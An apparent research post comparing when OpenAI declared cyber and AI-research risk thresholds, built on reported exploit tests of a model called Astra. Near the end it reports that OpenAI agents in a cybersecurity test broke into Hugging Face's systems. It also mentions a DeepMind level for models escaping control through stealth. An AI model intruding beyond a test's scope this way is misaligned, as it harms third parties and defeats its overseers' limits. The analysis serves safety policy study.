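| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Meets Critical in cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Meets High in AI Self-improvement |

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed it did.

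The most direct evidence came from tests on a web browser and an operating system, both widely used and hardened. OpenAI's security experts supervised the tests for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its work. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both products and built working exploits. It first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It completed the operating system task within 12 hours.

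Astra also got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI warned that the model might have memorized some of these flaws during training, so the company built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

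OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against many hardened systems, and two successes in its own laboratory don't obviously count as many. The company may have used a looser standard of hardening than Irregular did, or it may have chosen the higher rating as a precaution. Later results from GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI also rated Critical, provide more evidence of scale. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. But people took part in that work, so the numbers don't show what the model could do alone.

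### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it must claim about biology | What it must claim about cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Capability order | Models could help novices before they could match an engineering assistant | Models could attack hardened systems alone before they could match an engineering assistant |
| Threshold placement | Helping a novice is an easier test than matching an assistant | Attacking hardened systems alone is also an easier test than matching an assistant |
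| Declaration rule | OpenAI accepted weaker evidence in biology than in AI research | OpenAI could prove a successful attack more easily than a gain in research |

Threshold placement seemed the most natural explanation for biology, but its claim about cybersecurity is surprising. A model at High in AI research works as an assistant whose mistakes a researcher can correct, while a model at Critical in cybersecurity has to succeed without that help. OpenAI also describes the first level as an early milestone and warns that a model at the second could lead to catastrophe. If the company had set its thresholds by risk alone, the AI research threshold should have been easier to reach.

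The research threshold is also harder because it covers a wider range of work. High requires a benefit to every OpenAI researcher, whatever they work on, and models are much better at some research tasks than others. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's follow-up to its September post of the same name, estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models.

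An attacker needs only one way into a system, so they can concentrate on whatever the model does well. A researcher whose job includes all three kinds of task gets much less from a model that is good at only one of them. The Critical threshold requires success against many systems, but the work is the same general kind each time.

Attackers can also make better use of an unreliable model than researchers can. Running an exploit shows whether it works, so the model can keep trying until one does. A model that succeeds on 25% of independent attempts has about a 94% chance of at least one success in ten. In research, it may take days or an expert's judgement to tell which of ten answers is right. A success rate that is too low for a good research assistant can therefore be enough to make a model dangerous in an attacker's hands.

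Threshold placement can explain the cyber dates only if the research threshold is hard to reach because it covers so much work and success is slow to check. This differs from the familiar claim that developers set a low bar for biology. Developers declared AI research levels after a threshold for helping beginners and also after one for outdoing specialists, so the research threshold itself probably explains part of the delay.

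### Coding skill and research skill

According to the capability-order explanation, research needs more than skill with code, so models became dangerous attackers before they became valuable research assistants. Cybersecurity is a better test of this explanation than biology because attacking software and doing AI research both consist largely of working with code on a computer. A difference between them is therefore less likely to come from laboratory skills or access to materials.

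Astra supports the explanation, since it reached Critical in cybersecurity while its research score remained below the indicative threshold for High. In November, the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol showed the same pattern. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity but only Astra High in AI research. OpenAI had released no model rated High in AI research but below Critical in cybersecurity.

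Cyber ability also rose sharply before September, whereas AI research ability did so afterwards. Irregular's tests showed no improvement in cyberattacks from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, though Mowshowitz judged from all the cyber results that the newer model was moderately more capable. The same update took the model over the High threshold in AI research.

Of the three success rates for OpenAI's agents, the lowest was for writing code. This does not fit the simplest form of the capability-order explanation, in which models can code but lack judgement. The explanation would fit better if models code well when they can check the result quickly, and less well when the code has to fit into a large system and keep working there. That would explain how Astra could break into a hardened browser while OpenAI's agents still failed most of one kind of programming task. But the agents' tasks and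 Astra's tests differed in many ways, including how much computing power the models could use, so this remains a guess.

Cybersecurity can't confirm the capability-order explanation for biology, because the evidence of ability in the two fields was so different. Astra built working exploits, whereas Active Site's trial found no clear practical benefit for novices. It is possible both that cyber ability arrived before research ability and that OpenAI declared High in biology before its models could give novices much practical help.

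### A working exploit as proof

A successful exploit is its own proof, because an expert can run it again and the software's maker can confirm the flaw and fix it. No single event like this can show that a model has had the same effect as giving every researcher a good assistant.

OpenAI's survey of its researchers shows how hard that effect is to establish. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of the people on their team to keep their coding agents for three months. Taken literally, a team of ten would be about as productive with six people and the agents as with ten people and no agents. The agents would then be worth two-thirds of a colleague to each of the six (10/6 − 1 = 0.67). Whether that equals a very good mid-career engineer depends on how such an engineer compares with the average team member, and on how carefully people answered a question about a hypothetical trade.

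OpenAI's wording varied in the way this explanation predicts. In September 2026, fourteen months after its first biological declaration, it still described its High classification in biology as a precaution and wrote that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. In cybersecurity, it replaced "may meet" with "meets" as soon as it had gathered more evidence. In AI research, it went straight from "below High" to "meets High".

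OpenAI first declared High in both biology and cybersecurity as a precaution, while it was unsure whether its models had reached that level. It did not do this in AI research. This difference strengthens the declaration-rule explanation, although the same pattern would have appeared if OpenAI had less doubt that its earlier models were below High in AI research.

A difference in standards could explain most of the eleven-week gap between Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI research. By 18 August, OpenAI had grounds to declare Critical in cybersecurity as a precaution. By the standard it had used in biology, it could also have declared High in AI research on 3 September, when it released Astra's test results. Cybersecurity would then have led by about two weeks, which is too short a gap to show which ability came first.

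OpenAI declared High in cybersecurity in February. Even if it had declared the research level as a precaution in September, that would have been about seven months later. This longer gap must mean either that models became capable attackers before they became capable research assistants, or that the research threshold was harder to reach.

Reluctance to accept burdensome safeguards doesn't explain the order, because OpenAI declared the more demanding level first. Critical in cybersecurity carried much heavier obligations than High in AI research, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

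However, OpenAI had a recent reason to be careful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but after the attack OpenAI would have found it hard to defend assuming that a more capable model was below the risk threshold when the evidence was uncertain. The attack could therefore have led OpenAI to make the cyber declaration earlier, without any change in Astra's abilities.

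### A single developer's thresholds

All of these comparisons depend on OpenAI, which wrote the thresholds, chose most of the tests and decided what the results meant. Astra and the two GPT-6.2 models are also closely related, so they should not count as three independent cases. If their training favoured cyberattack skills over research skills, all three could show the same order even if another company's models would not.

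At least one other developer's model could also attack well-protected software. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #193* that GLM 5.3, whose weights are public, had compromised Firefox. One successful attack doesn't measure how useful the model would be to AI researchers, so it doesn't show whether the order was the same.

Anthropic can't provide a clear second case because the policy it used in 2025 had formal capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research but none for cyberattacks. No matter how good Claude became at cyberattacks, that alone could not have led to a declaration under those thresholds.

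Google DeepMind does have a critical level for cyberattacks, and its 2025 alerts partly match OpenAI's order, although an alert is not a declaration. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert before Deep Think set off the biological one, and neither model set off an alert for AI research. Cybersecurity therefore came before AI research, as it did at OpenAI, but it also came before biology.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework makes future comparisons harder. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, the company added one of its new lower levels for CBRN weapons and another for a model's ability to escape human control through stealth, but none for cyberattacks or for speeding up AI research. A Gemini model could now reach a biological level before a cyber or research level simply because, of the three, only biology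 has a new lower level.
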